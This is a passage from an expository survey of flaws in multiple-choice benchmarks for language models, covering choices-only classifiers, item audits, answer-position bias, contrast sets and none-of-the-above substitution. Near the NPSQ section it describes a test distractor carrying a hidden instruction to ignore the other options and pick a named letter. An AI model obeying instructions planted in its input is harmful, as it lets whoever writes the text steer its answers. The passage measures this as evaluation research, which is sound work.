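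The design goes back to research on language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Nobody can judge whether the premise implies the hypothesis without reading both, so a classifier that does better than always giving the most common answer must be using traces of the answer in the hypothesis. In a multiple-choice test, the hidden stem corresponds to the premise.

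### What a trained classifier can find

Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrow task. When a benchmark came with training questions, they used those. Otherwise they split its test questions at random, trained on one half and tested on the other.

| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier's accuracy | Chance-normalised accuracy |
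|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag (a filtered HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

The raw scores for MMLU and MMLU-Pro are only two points apart, but the values in the last column are 0.19 for MMLU, from (4 × 0.39 − 1)/3, and 0.34 for MMLU-Pro, from (10 × 0.41 − 1)/9. By this measure, the options in MMLU-Pro reveal nearly twice as much about the correct answers as those in MMLU, the test it was meant to improve on.

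The MMMU-Pro score may be inflated. The benchmark contains the same questions in two forms, as text with an image and as a screenshot, and Chandak and colleagues combined the two sets. Unless both forms of each question were on the same side of the train-test split, some of the test options were also in the classifier's training data.

A high score can reflect the classifier's knowledge as well as surface cues such as style or length. Qwen3-4B had learned a great deal about the world before it was fine-tuned, and some options are false whatever the question is. TruthfulQA sets true statements against popular misconceptions, so a classifier that recognises the misconceptions can do well without any cue in the wording. Chandak and colleagues also beat chance with DeBERTa, a much smaller and older type of model, which suggests that detecting part of the difference between right and wrong options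 takes little knowledge.

### Why the score is only a lower bound

A high score from a classifier shows that the options contain cues or other differences, but a low score doesn't rule them out. The classifier may be too small or have too few examples to learn from, and a better one might score higher on the same test. On HellaSwag, T5, the older model in the 2024 study of choices-only prompting, reached 72.1% after training on the options, and Qwen3-4B reached 87%. Training also affects the score. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it with the options, and 41% after fine-tuning.

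For a two-option test, the bound has an exact form. Let P(x) be the probability of seeing a particular pair of options x, in that order, when the right answer comes first, and Q(x) the probability of seeing the same pair when the right answer comes second. If both cases are equally common, the best possible classifier picks the first option whenever P(x) is larger than Q(x) and the second option otherwise. Its accuracy is

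½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible pairs. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the difference between them, so this becomes

½ (1 + TV), with TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is the total variation distance, which Chandak and colleagues name as the theoretical measure of separability. It is 0 if the pairs look the same whether the right answer comes first or second, and 1 if a perfect classifier could always tell which option is right. If a classifier's true accuracy is A, TV is at least 2A − 1, with equality for the best possible classifier. This is also the formula for chance-normalised accuracy with two options. The 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA v2 therefore implies a TV of about 0.66 or more, allowing for some sampling error.

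Chandak and colleagues describe their accuracies as a lower bound on the share of questions that can be solved without the stem. But raw accuracy can overstate that share because it includes lucky guesses. A classifier that solved 19% of MMLU and guessed on the rest would also score 39%. The normalised figure is a better estimate of the share a classifier can solve.

### The repairs of TruthfulQA and HellaSwag

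Both benchmarks were revised to try to remove shortcuts of this kind. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), a post that Chandak and colleagues recount, Turner and Kurzeja found that picking the odd one out in the common four-option version of TruthfulQA gave high accuracy without the question.

Suppose a question's four options say that a habit causes arthritis, swollen joints, weak fingers, or nothing in particular. The first three are versions of one misconception and the fourth denies it, so a test-taker can pick out the odd option without knowing what the habit is.

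The benchmark's makers responded with TruthfulQA v2, which has one right and one wrong answer per question. With two options, neither is the odd one out, which removes that strategy. But the trained classifier still gets 83%. It may have learned that true answers tend to be more cautious, or it may know which statements are misconceptions. The score doesn't distinguish between these, and the first would be a much worse fault in a test of truthfulness.

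Chizhov and colleagues showed that prompted models could score up to 70% on HellaSwag without seeing the text they were supposed to continue. They filtered out faulty items and published the rest as GoldenSwag. Choices-only prompting works less well on GoldenSwag, but the trained classifier does better on it (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

Chandak and colleagues take this as a sign that such shortcuts are hard to remove. The repair can't have created new ones, because GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag and deleting some items can't add a cue to the others. More likely, the classifier's average rose because the filter also removed items with two acceptable continuations, where no classifier can reliably pick the official answer. The result shows that a benchmark can pass a test with prompted models even though a trained classifier can separate its right and wrong options almost perfectly.

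### Why distractors written by models leave cues

On HellaSwag, the classifier could succeed just by telling human-written endings from machine-written ones. The same risk arises whenever a benchmark builder keeps a human-written key and asks a model for more distractors. The new options may be longer or more uniform than the old ones. If the model writes them by making small changes to the key, the key will share features with all of them, which is also a cue.

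MMLU-Pro is the clearest case, because it consists largely of MMLU items with distractors added by GPT-4 Turbo. The classifier scores 41% on MMLU-Pro and 39% on four-option MMLU items. This is about what one would expect if it could recognise all six added distractors and only had to choose among the four original options. The comparison is only rough, since the two benchmarks don't contain exactly the same questions.

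A difference between the writers of the right and wrong options can't explain every case. YourBench is a tool that has one language model write a question and all of its options from a source document. On a replica of MMLU that its makers produced this way, the classifier scored 61%, far above the 39% on the original. The model could draw on the document for the right answer but had to invent the wrong ones, which may leave a difference in detail or plausibility.

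SuperGPQA fits the same pattern. GPQA took explicit steps against choices-only shortcuts. On SuperGPQA, a much larger test that experts wrote with the help of language models, the classifier still scored 34%, where chance is 10%. These comparisons are consistent, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty. A cleaner test would have people and models write distractors for the same questions and train one classifier on each set.

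### BenchMarker: three checks on each item

A classifier gives one number for a whole benchmark and doesn't identify the faulty items. BenchMarker, the toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, examines items one at a time and uses language models as judges. It looks for three kinds of flaw:

- **Contamination.** The toolkit searches Google for the stem together with the correct answer, and GPT-5 judges whether the item itself appears in the results. A page that only contains the relevant fact doesn't count.
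- **Shortcuts.** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each see the options alone, choose an answer and guess the missing question. An item counts as having a shortcut if a model picks the key but guesses a different question. The majority of the three decides.
- **Writing errors.** Judges check the item against 19 rules that Tarrant and colleagues used in 2006 to assess nursing examinations. Each rule has its own prompt, with a definition and six examples.

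The shortcut rule does not apply to items where a model recovers the real question, because Balepur and colleagues consider that kind of success less of a problem.

Some of the writing rules concern clues, such as options of unequal length, implausible distractors, and a key that repeats words from the stem. Others concern clarity or good form, such as avoiding negative stems and putting numerical options in order. An item can break several of these without offering a shortcut.

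### Do the judges agree with people?

To test the judges, Balepur and colleagues assembled 8,042 human judgments. They made about half of these on items from the twelve benchmarks and took the other 4,123 from an earlier study of university examinations. For each flaw, one researcher labelled all the items and a second labelled a sample, and their agreement was above 80%.

| Check | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement if every item is called sound | Cohen's kappa |
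|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GPT-5 with Google | 71% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors, benchmark items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Writing errors, university examinations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

The contamination check is right for 86% of the items it flags. This figure and its other scores imply that it detects only a little over half of the items that people could find online, so its estimates of contamination are probably too low.

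The figure for shortcuts is less reassuring than it looks because the annotators judged whether the guessed question and the original tested the same thing, not whether the item had a shallow cue. Their labels therefore validate the matching step, but it is still an assumption that a mismatch reveals a shortcut.

Errors by the judges also add up over 19 rules. If each judge wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, independently of the others, about a quarter of flawless items would be marked with two or more violations. On the university examinations, where each rule is rarely broken, calling every item sound would agree with people more often than Gemini does. BenchMarker reduces the problem by using whichever model did best on each rule, but its rates of writing errors are still rougher estimates than its rates for the other two flaws.

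### The audit of twelve benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues ran the toolkit on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. The second column of figures below gives the share of items that at least two of the three models answered correctly from the options alone. This share includes items where the models had recovered the question, which the toolkit later set aside. The last column covers items with at least two violations because Tarrant and colleagues considered such items unacceptable.

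| Benchmark | Writers | Found online | Solved from the options | Flagged as shortcut | Two or more writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (mathematics) | Examiners | 24% | 38% | 21% | 25% |
| ARC | Examiners | 38% | 55% | 6% | 43% |
| AQuA (algebra) | Examiners | 17% | 22% | 20% | 44% |
| MMLU | Examiners | 45% | 49% | 9% | 64% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with models | 6% | 27% | 10% | 77% |
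| OpenBookQA (school science) | Paid annotators | 4% | 51% | 21% | 90% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | Paid annotators | 5% | 88% | 20% | 92% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | Paid annotators | 0% | 52% | 23% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | Paid annotators | 6% | 14% | 4% | 96% |
| QASC (school science) | Paid annotators | 6% | 13% | 4% | 97% |
| TruthfulQA | Its authors | 47% | 83% | 6% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | A language model | 0% | 84% | 14% | 100% |

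Items from real examinations have far fewer writing errors than other items. They are also more likely to be online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites. HellaSwag's 100% is partly due to its design, because its items ask for the continuation of an unfinished text and the rules forbid incomplete stems.

The two middle columns of figures support the view that choices-only accuracy exaggerates the problem. On TruthfulQA, the models solved 83% of items from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. In most of the other cases, the models had reconstructed the question. TruthfulQA items are also the most likely to be online, so the models may have remembered some of those questions instead of inferring them.

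On other benchmarks, many of the flags may come from lucky guesses. AQuA has five options, so a blind guesser would be right 20% of the time and would rarely come up with the original question. The models solved 22% of AQuA's items and BenchMarker flagged 20%, so almost all of those flags could be luck. The majority vote removes some lucky guesses, but fewer than it would if the three models guessed independently. PIQA and SocialIQA, which have only two and three options, also have high rates. Requiring the same answer across several orders of the options, as in the study of the Ukrainian judges' examination, would remove much of this noise.

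### Why flagged items are not easier

If shortcuts inflate scores, models should do better on items that have them. Balepur and colleagues tested this by giving ten models the full questions. With all items pooled, accuracy was about 77% on both the items flagged for shortcuts and the rest. With the twelve benchmarks weighted equally, it was 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the rest.

When they instead divided the items by whether the three models had solved them from the options alone, the ten models averaged 84.5% on the solved items and 69.0% on the others. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' earlier finding that removing items solved without the question lowers a benchmark's scores.

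The two comparisons group the same items differently, which is easier to see when the items are split three ways. The middle row follows from the other published averages by subtraction.

| Items | Share of all items | Accuracy with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the options and flagged | 12% | 77% |
| Solved from the options but not flagged | 37% | about 87% |
| Not solved from the options | 51% | 69% |

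Items in the middle row are mostly those where the models recovered the question. A model that can recover a question from four options and answer it is usually strong in the subject, so it also does well when it is given the question. These easy items produce the high average for choices-only success. In the shortcut comparison, they count as sound, so they offset the harder items in the bottom row and raise the sound group's average to that of the flagged group.

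Scores are about eight points higher on flagged items than on those the models couldn't solve from the options alone. The cue may still help when the question is present, or these items may be easier for some other reason. The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody changed the cue while keeping the rest of the item the same. The equal averages are therefore weak evidence that shortcuts do no harm.

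SuperGPQA is an exception, with models scoring 53% on flagged items and 47% on the rest. It is the hardest of the twelve benchmarks, and several models in the 2025 study of reasoning did almost as well on it without the question as with it. A cue should make the most difference where a model can't work out the answer properly.

Removing the flagged items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved models by up to two places, more than random deletions of the same size did. Models were also less accurate on items with writing errors (75% against 83%), so bad writing in these benchmarks seems to hinder models more often than it helps them.

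### What earlier repairs changed

Balepur and colleagues also ran the toolkit on three revised benchmarks: GoldenSwag, MMLU-Pro, and MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU that corrects wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions.

| Benchmark | Found online | Flagged as shortcut | Share of writing rules broken | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0% | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag | 0% | 34% | 44% | 84% |
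| MMLU | 45% | 12% | 12% | 79% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 12% | 15% | 63% |
| MMLU-Redux | 44% | 13% | 12% | 81% |

The shortcut rates in this comparison match those from GPT-5 alone. A majority vote puts the HellaSwag rate at 14%, so the rate depends considerably on the choice of judge.

Each revision achieved its main aim. GoldenSwag cut the share of items with more than one right answer from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length from 52% to 43%. But the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%. As with the classifier's score, this increase must come from which items the filter kept.

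MMLU-Pro lowered accuracy, as intended, but partly because more of its questions have more than one defensible answer. The share of such questions rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", and an added distractor is "does not change". A model that knows the answer has to choose between two ways of expressing it, which makes the question harder but no better at measuring knowledge of physics.

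BenchMarker found no increase in shortcuts from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, although the trained classifier did much better relative to chance on MMLU-Pro. These results are compatible because lucky guesses become rarer with more options, so real shortcuts could have increased even though the rate stayed at 12%. A classifier can also learn from thousands of examples what GPT-4 Turbo's distractors tend to look like, while a prompted model sees only one item.

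Asking a model to repair the items doesn't yet work well either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA items with a list of each item's writing errors and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64% with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet, and to 68% with Qwen 235B. Between 56% and 68% of the rewritten items had a new error. The toolkit's own judges decided what counted as an error, so some of the new errors may be false alarms.

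### Where models place the right answer

A model that writes a multiple-choice question and its options also places the correct answer among them. For *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models to write four-option questions on five school subjects and thirty news articles. Five models that can process images wrote further questions about pictures. None of the models spread the correct answers evenly across the answer positions.

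When writing questions, models from the same family tended to put the right answer in similar positions. Llama models mostly put it at A in questions about school subjects. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models put it at B most often, and Gemini models at B and C, much like the human question writers who favour the middle of the list. Nearly all the models put it at D too rarely.

Tang and colleagues measure the imbalance by adding up how far each position's share is from 25%. Half of that sum is the share of right answers that would have to move to make the spread even. For the school-subject questions, this comes to about 12% for Mistral-7B, the most even of the ten, and about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least. Larger models were not generally better. (The paper also reports a figure called RStd, but it describes how right answers are spread over the positions, not how accuracy varies between them.)

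The researchers then removed the letters and asked for four answers plus the text of the right one. This made most models more likely to put the right answer first:

| Model | Right answer first, with letters | Right answer first, without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
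| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

The increase was significant for nine of the ten models. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put the right answer third 48.5% of the time when the options had no letters. A plausible reason for the trend is that the easiest way to write an item is to state the right answer and then invent wrong ones. Letters may weaken this tendency because models have been trained on many lettered tests in which the position of the right answer varies.

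Tang and colleagues also looked for signs that a model settles on the right answer's position before it writes any options. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) at the end of the stem, and these predicted the position better than chance. But the signal may reflect the positions of earlier answers rather than a plan for that particular item. The prompts asked for a batch of questions at once, and the main version of this test told the models to balance the answer key, so earlier answers could help predict the next one.

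A second experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers took 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B had put the right answer at A and shifted its activations near the end of the stem in the direction associated with B. At the best setting, the answer moved to B in about 22% of cases, compared with 8 to 10% for strong changes in random directions. But the intervention often changed more than the position. One question about the largest desert became a question about the largest continent, and in other cases the model named B as correct although the right answer was still at A.

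The uneven key is a practical problem for benchmark builders. If Llama-3.2-3B wrote a test and nobody reordered the options, a test-taker who always chose A would score 47%, or 0.29 after normalisation. A classifier trained on that test would also learn to favour A, so its score would no longer measure the wording alone. Telling the models to balance the key helped, especially those trained to reason, but smaller models still struggled. Shuffling the options after the model has written them works for every model and takes almost no effort.

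## Altering items while the question is shown

To test whether a model uses clues in the options when it also has the question, researchers keep the question in the prompt and change the options. Trained classifiers and choices-only prompts can't show this. Without the question, Gemini could pick the car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen, but it might not use that clue after reading that the question is about heat.

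### What subtraction can show

Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer. Suppose a model's accuracy is A with the question and C without it. Let q be the share of items it gets right only with the question, o the share it gets right only without it, and b the share it gets right both times. Then A = b + q and C = b + o, so

A − C = q − o

Since o can't be negative, q is at least A − C. If a model scores 90% with the question and 50% without it, it gets at least 40% of the items right only when it has the question.

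The upper limit on q is 1 − C, because the model got every item in q wrong without the question. In the 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone, so even a perfect score with the question would put the lower bound at only 44.3%. GPT-5 might use the question on all of the other 55.7% of items or on none of them. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered directly scored about the same with and without the question, so their lower bound is close to zero and the subtraction shows almost nothing about whether they use the question.

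Lucky guesses make this undecided share look larger than it is. After the correction for chance, GPT-5's score corresponds to solving about 41% of the ARC items from the options and gaining the other 15 points through lucky guesses. It may well need the question to answer the guessed items reliably.

The bound also doesn't show how a model uses the question. Some clues work only when the question is shown, such as an option that repeats a word from the stem or is the only one to fit its grammar. A model could also use the question to rule out two options and then pick the longer of the two that remain. Items answered in these ways can count towards A − C even though the model hasn't shown that it knows the answer.

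In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested more directly whether models rely on the options when they also have the question.

### Pairs of questions with the same options

A contrast set is a small collection of altered items in which the alteration should change the answer. Balepur and Rudinger used pairs of questions that have the same two options but different right answers. For example, the right answer might be "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. As with the pairs that *Artifacts or Abduction* recommends, a model that ignores the question can't average more than 50% on these pairs.

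Writing good pairs by hand is slow, and a language model might add clues of its own, so the researchers searched for pairs among 7,611 existing questions. These came from six benchmarks of science and common sense: ARC, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, QASC, PIQA and SocialIQA. The search had four steps:

1. Treat every item as a point in a network.
2. Link two items if the right answer to each means the same as a distractor in the other. A program compared the meanings, so "rain" could match "rainfall".
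3. Find the largest set of links in which no item appears twice.
4. For each link, give both questions the same two options, which are their two right answers.

The second step keeps the wrong option plausible, because a test-writer had already used an equivalent one as a distractor for that question. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the new items with versions using a randomly chosen distractor, and all three found the matched distractors more plausible. The final set had 820 questions.

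Balepur and Rudinger tested twelve models from the LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi families. They reasoned that a model which relied on clues in the options more than the other models did would drop in the ranking on the contrast set. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Tau was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Barring ties, this means the rankings disagreed on only four of the 66 pairs in the first case and three in the second. The researchers concluded that none of the models owed its rank mainly to choices-only shortcuts.

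This is good evidence about differences between models, but it can't show whether they share a shortcut. If clues added ten points to every model's score, all twelve would lose those points on the contrast set and the ranking would stay the same.

Accuracy on the pairs is more informative. A model that gets both questions in a pair right must have changed its answer in response to the question. If its accuracy on the whole set is s, it must get both questions right in at least a fraction 2s − 1 of the pairs, so a score of 80% would mean at least 60% of pairs. These results can't be compared directly with the model's score on the original items, because those had up to eight options and the new ones have two.

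The contrast set also has a different mix of questions from the benchmarks it came from. CommonsenseQA and QASC supplied 662 of its 820 questions. In the BenchMarker audit, these two benchmarks had the fewest items that models could solve from the options alone. PIQA and SocialIQA, where models solved more than half of the items this way, made up half of the original questions but only 57 of the 820. The audit used newer models and different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the experiment seems to have tested reliance on clues mostly on questions that offered few of them. This weakens the researchers' argument that their result should also hold for benchmarks with lower choices-only accuracy.

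All twelve models were base models without chat training. The 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues covers newer models, but it removes the question instead of changing it. The wide gaps on ARC and MMLU show that these models don't answer from the options alone, which is a weaker finding than the one from the contrast set.

### How much the question changes the probabilities

In *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) find that for between 20% and 60% of a model's choices, the options have more influence than the question. This seems to contradict the contrast-set result.

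For each item, their method measures the lead in log-probability of a model's top-ranked option over its second, first with the question shown and then with it blanked out. The researchers attribute the lead without the question to the options, and the rest of the original lead to the question. If the options' part is larger, they count the decision as choice-driven. For example, if the lead is 3 with the question and 2 without it, the options contribute 2 and the question 1, so the decision is choice-driven.

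The share of choice-driven decisions was roughly 20% to 40% when the prompt listed the options. It was 50% to 60% when the prompt left out the list and the program compared how likely each option was as a continuation of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, the decisions divided as follows:

| Format | Question-driven, right | Question-driven, wrong | Choice-driven, right | Choice-driven, wrong |
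|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options listed, letters compared | 53.8% | 22.6% | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Options listed, full texts compared | 48.7% | 26.9% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| Options not listed | 28.2% | 19.8% | 16.4% | 35.6% |

When the model answered by letter, the usual format for MMLU, it scored about 68%, and 14 of those points came from decisions influenced more by the choices than by the question. The question had more influence on about three quarters of its decisions, so the paper's title fits well only for the format without a list of choices.

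The 14 points don't measure cheating either. Choice-driven answers in the letter format were right 60% of the time, compared with 70% for question-driven ones. A model could reach 60% through clues in the wording, but also by inferring the question or recognising false options. The measure also includes selection bias, because a bias towards the letter A remains when the question is blank. As the example shows, an answer can count as choice-driven even when the question made the model more certain of it.

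The two studies are therefore compatible. A model can favor an option before it is given the question and still choose a different one when the question requires it. If most models favor an option in this way about equally often, their ranking won't change much on a contrast set.

Cho and colleagues also propose a way to score models that removes this initial preference. For each option x, their Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ) is

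NPSQ = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

where P(x | Q, C) is the probability of x when the model sees the question and the options, and P(x | C) is its probability when the question is blank. The top of the fraction is the amount by which the question raises the option's log-probability, and the bottom is the largest rise possible. The score is 0 if the question makes no difference, 1 if it makes the model certain of x, and negative if it makes x less likely. The program takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer.

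Suppose a model gives option 1 a probability of 0.60 without the question and 0.55 with it, while option 2 goes from 0.10 to 0.35. Ordinary scoring picks option 1, but NPSQ picks option 2 because its score is 0.54, compared with −0.17 for option 1. This is an improvement if option 1 led because of a clue. If option 1 is right and the question only made the model slightly less sure of it, NPSQ introduces an error.

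To test the score, the researchers replaced one distractor with text that no person would choose. On HellaSwag, without a list of options in the prompt, Llama chose the distractor "Hello, everyone." 93% of the time, and accuracy fell by 54 points. With NPSQ, it chose that distractor less than 0.2% of the time. The error comes mainly from the scoring method. A short greeting is likely text almost anywhere, so comparing raw likelihoods favours it regardless of the model's knowledge.

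Another test used MMLU with listed options and letter answers. One distractor included an instruction to ignore the other options and named a letter as the best answer. Llama chose this distractor 27% of the time with ordinary scoring and 10% with NPSQ. This mostly tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in an option, which ordinary distractors don't contain. Neither result is strong evidence of how often models rely on normal clues such as length.

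Unlike the contrast set, NPSQ also changed the ranking of some models. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that some strong models understand less than their scores suggest. However, a new scoring rule can reorder models for other reasons, including the kind of error in the worked example.

### Replacing the right answer with "none of the above"

Researchers can also alter an item through none-of-the-above substitution, which keeps the question but replaces an option, often the correct one, with a statement that no other option is correct. In the MMLU question about glucose, "none of the above" could replace the GLUT4 transporters. A model that answers using facts about how glucose enters muscle cells should then choose the new option, while one that just selects the most plausible option would probably choose insulin.

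The method only works if none of the remaining options is acceptable. Tam, Wu and colleagues give a counterexample from MMLU in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025). The question is about an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They used GPT-4o to filter out such questions. On a sample of 200, it agreed with people 72.4% of the time, so some faulty questions probably remained.

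Tam and colleagues tested 28 models, which they told to think step by step. They replaced the correct answer in one version of the test and a random wrong answer in another.

| Model | Original | Key replaced | Distractor replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.1% | 53.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.2% | 38.5% | 74.5% |
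| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

Average accuracy fell by 38.8 points when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, but by only 6.4 when it replaced a distractor. Gemma-2-9B and Claude 3 Haiku had the same original score, but Gemma scored nearly twice as high as Haiku when the correct answer was replaced. Haiku's accuracy fell less than Gemma's when a distractor was replaced. Both differences would be expected if Haiku were simply less likely to choose "none of the above", whether or not it was right.

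In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a random option in each item, sometimes removing the correct answer. They left an item unchanged if a trained classifier flagged it as asking for the best of several acceptable answers. Across 18 open models and six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped by about 12 points on average. The drops ranged from 7 points for a small reasoning model to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B.

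The drop is much smaller than the one Tam and colleagues found, mostly because the studies used different designs. Replacing a random option on a four-option test removes the correct answer a quarter of the time. Using the averages in the table, the expected drop is therefore 0.25 × 38.8 + 0.75 × 6.4 = 14.5 points, close to the 12 that Elhady and colleagues measured with other models and benchmarks.

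The change also affected how models compared with each other. Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 74.7%, just behind the 76.8% of Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times its size. On the altered tests, Qwen scored 54.9% and Llama 67.0%.

Telling models to think step by step only reduced the average drop from 5.6 points with direct answers to 5.2 on the three versions of MMLU in the study. But the drop with reasoning varied widely between models. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 14.6 points, while its instruction-tuned version lost 1.7. The two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 2.0 and 2.5.

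### Missing answers in medical tests

Medical researchers have used the same method because a doctor may face a case in which none of the suggested diagnoses is right. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations. A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and the researchers kept the 68 questions that passed. Almost a third failed, which suggests that unchecked substitution could create many faulty items, at least in medicine.

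On those 68 questions, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model. The sample is so small that one question is worth 1.5 points, but Llama's loss of 26 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, five of them reasoning models, in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*. Their preprint covers four clinical benchmarks, and the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in December 2025 covers five. They used only questions that models had answered correctly in their original form. For the five larger models, they drew 100 questions that all five had got right, and for the smaller ones, a separate set. They measured how often a model still gave the right response after they changed the question or its options.

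One change left no correct answer among the options. All eight models often failed to recognise this, even when "none of the above" was an option. When the researchers instead mentioned the possibility only in the instructions, most models responded correctly less than 40% of the time. Ignorance or a single unlucky attempt can't explain most of these failures, because the models had answered the original questions correctly and each reported answer was a majority vote over five attempts.

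Reasoning models were generally more consistent than the models they were built from, but not when the option was missing from the list. Wen and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can reinforce an early mistake. They conclude that models strongly prefer to choose an available option, a preference that would be dangerous in a clinic.

### Is the new option just unusual?

These results are often taken as evidence that models get ordinary questions right by picking the most plausible option. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would keep its score, because the medical content of the questions hasn't changed. Another explanation is that the model can work out the answer and detect that it is missing, but avoids an option that was rarely correct in its training data. Tam and colleagues found a "none of the above" option in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions.

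People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, cited by Tam and colleagues, students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. The models' average drop was about twice as large, but the students' result shows that a drop alone doesn't mean a test-taker can't reason about the subject.

The wording of the new option also matters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly chose "None of the above" 32% of the time, but "Answer not found" only 13% of the time. The two phrases mean the same thing here, so a test of knowledge alone shouldn't produce such a gap.

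The best evidence that the "none of the above" option itself causes trouble comes from a training experiment. Tam and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MMLU practice questions, some of which included the option. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of right and wrong answers to favour the right ones. They then compared the resulting model with one trained only on ordinary questions.

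| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained with "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MMLU | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| Key replaced | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| Distractor replaced | 64.1% | 54.7% |

Accuracy with the key missing doubled, although the model did hardly any better on ordinary questions. However, it also did worse when "none of the above" was wrong, so part of the gain came from choosing that option more often. Averaging the two altered tests cancels some of this effect. On that average, the model trained on ordinary questions was 17 points below its ordinary score, and the other was 7 points below. More than half of the original loss therefore seems to come from how the model handled the option, not from a lack of knowledge about the subjects. (Training could also have taught it to check each option more carefully.)

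Unfamiliarity with "none of the above" doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Elhady and colleagues gave their models five solved examples for direct answers, partly so that most prompts (about three in four, for questions with four options) would include one where "none of the above" was correct. The models still lost about 12 points. Models also didn't always ignore the option. In tests by Tam and colleagues, it lowered accuracy even when it replaced a distractor. If models had always ignored it, having one fewer distractor should have made the questions easier.

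The loss also depends on the subject. Tam and colleagues report a decline of 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. They suggest that a model calculates the answer to a mathematics question before looking for it in the list, so it can tell when the answer is missing. In ethics, it has to compare the options with each other. An unusual option would be equally unusual in both subjects, so the difference supports the view that models compare options when they can't work out an answer on their own. But ethics questions are also more likely to have a second acceptable answer, and if the filter misses some of these questions, reasonable choices would be marked wrong.

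The small losses of some reasoning models also fit the idea that working out the answer first helps, although those models may just be better at following unusual formats. Counting right answers after substitution can't separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to report how often each model chooses "none of the above" when that option is wrong. A model that notices missing answers would choose it much more often when the correct answer is removed than when it is still there. Being used to the option would instead make a model choose it more often in both cases.

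## Asking the same questions without options

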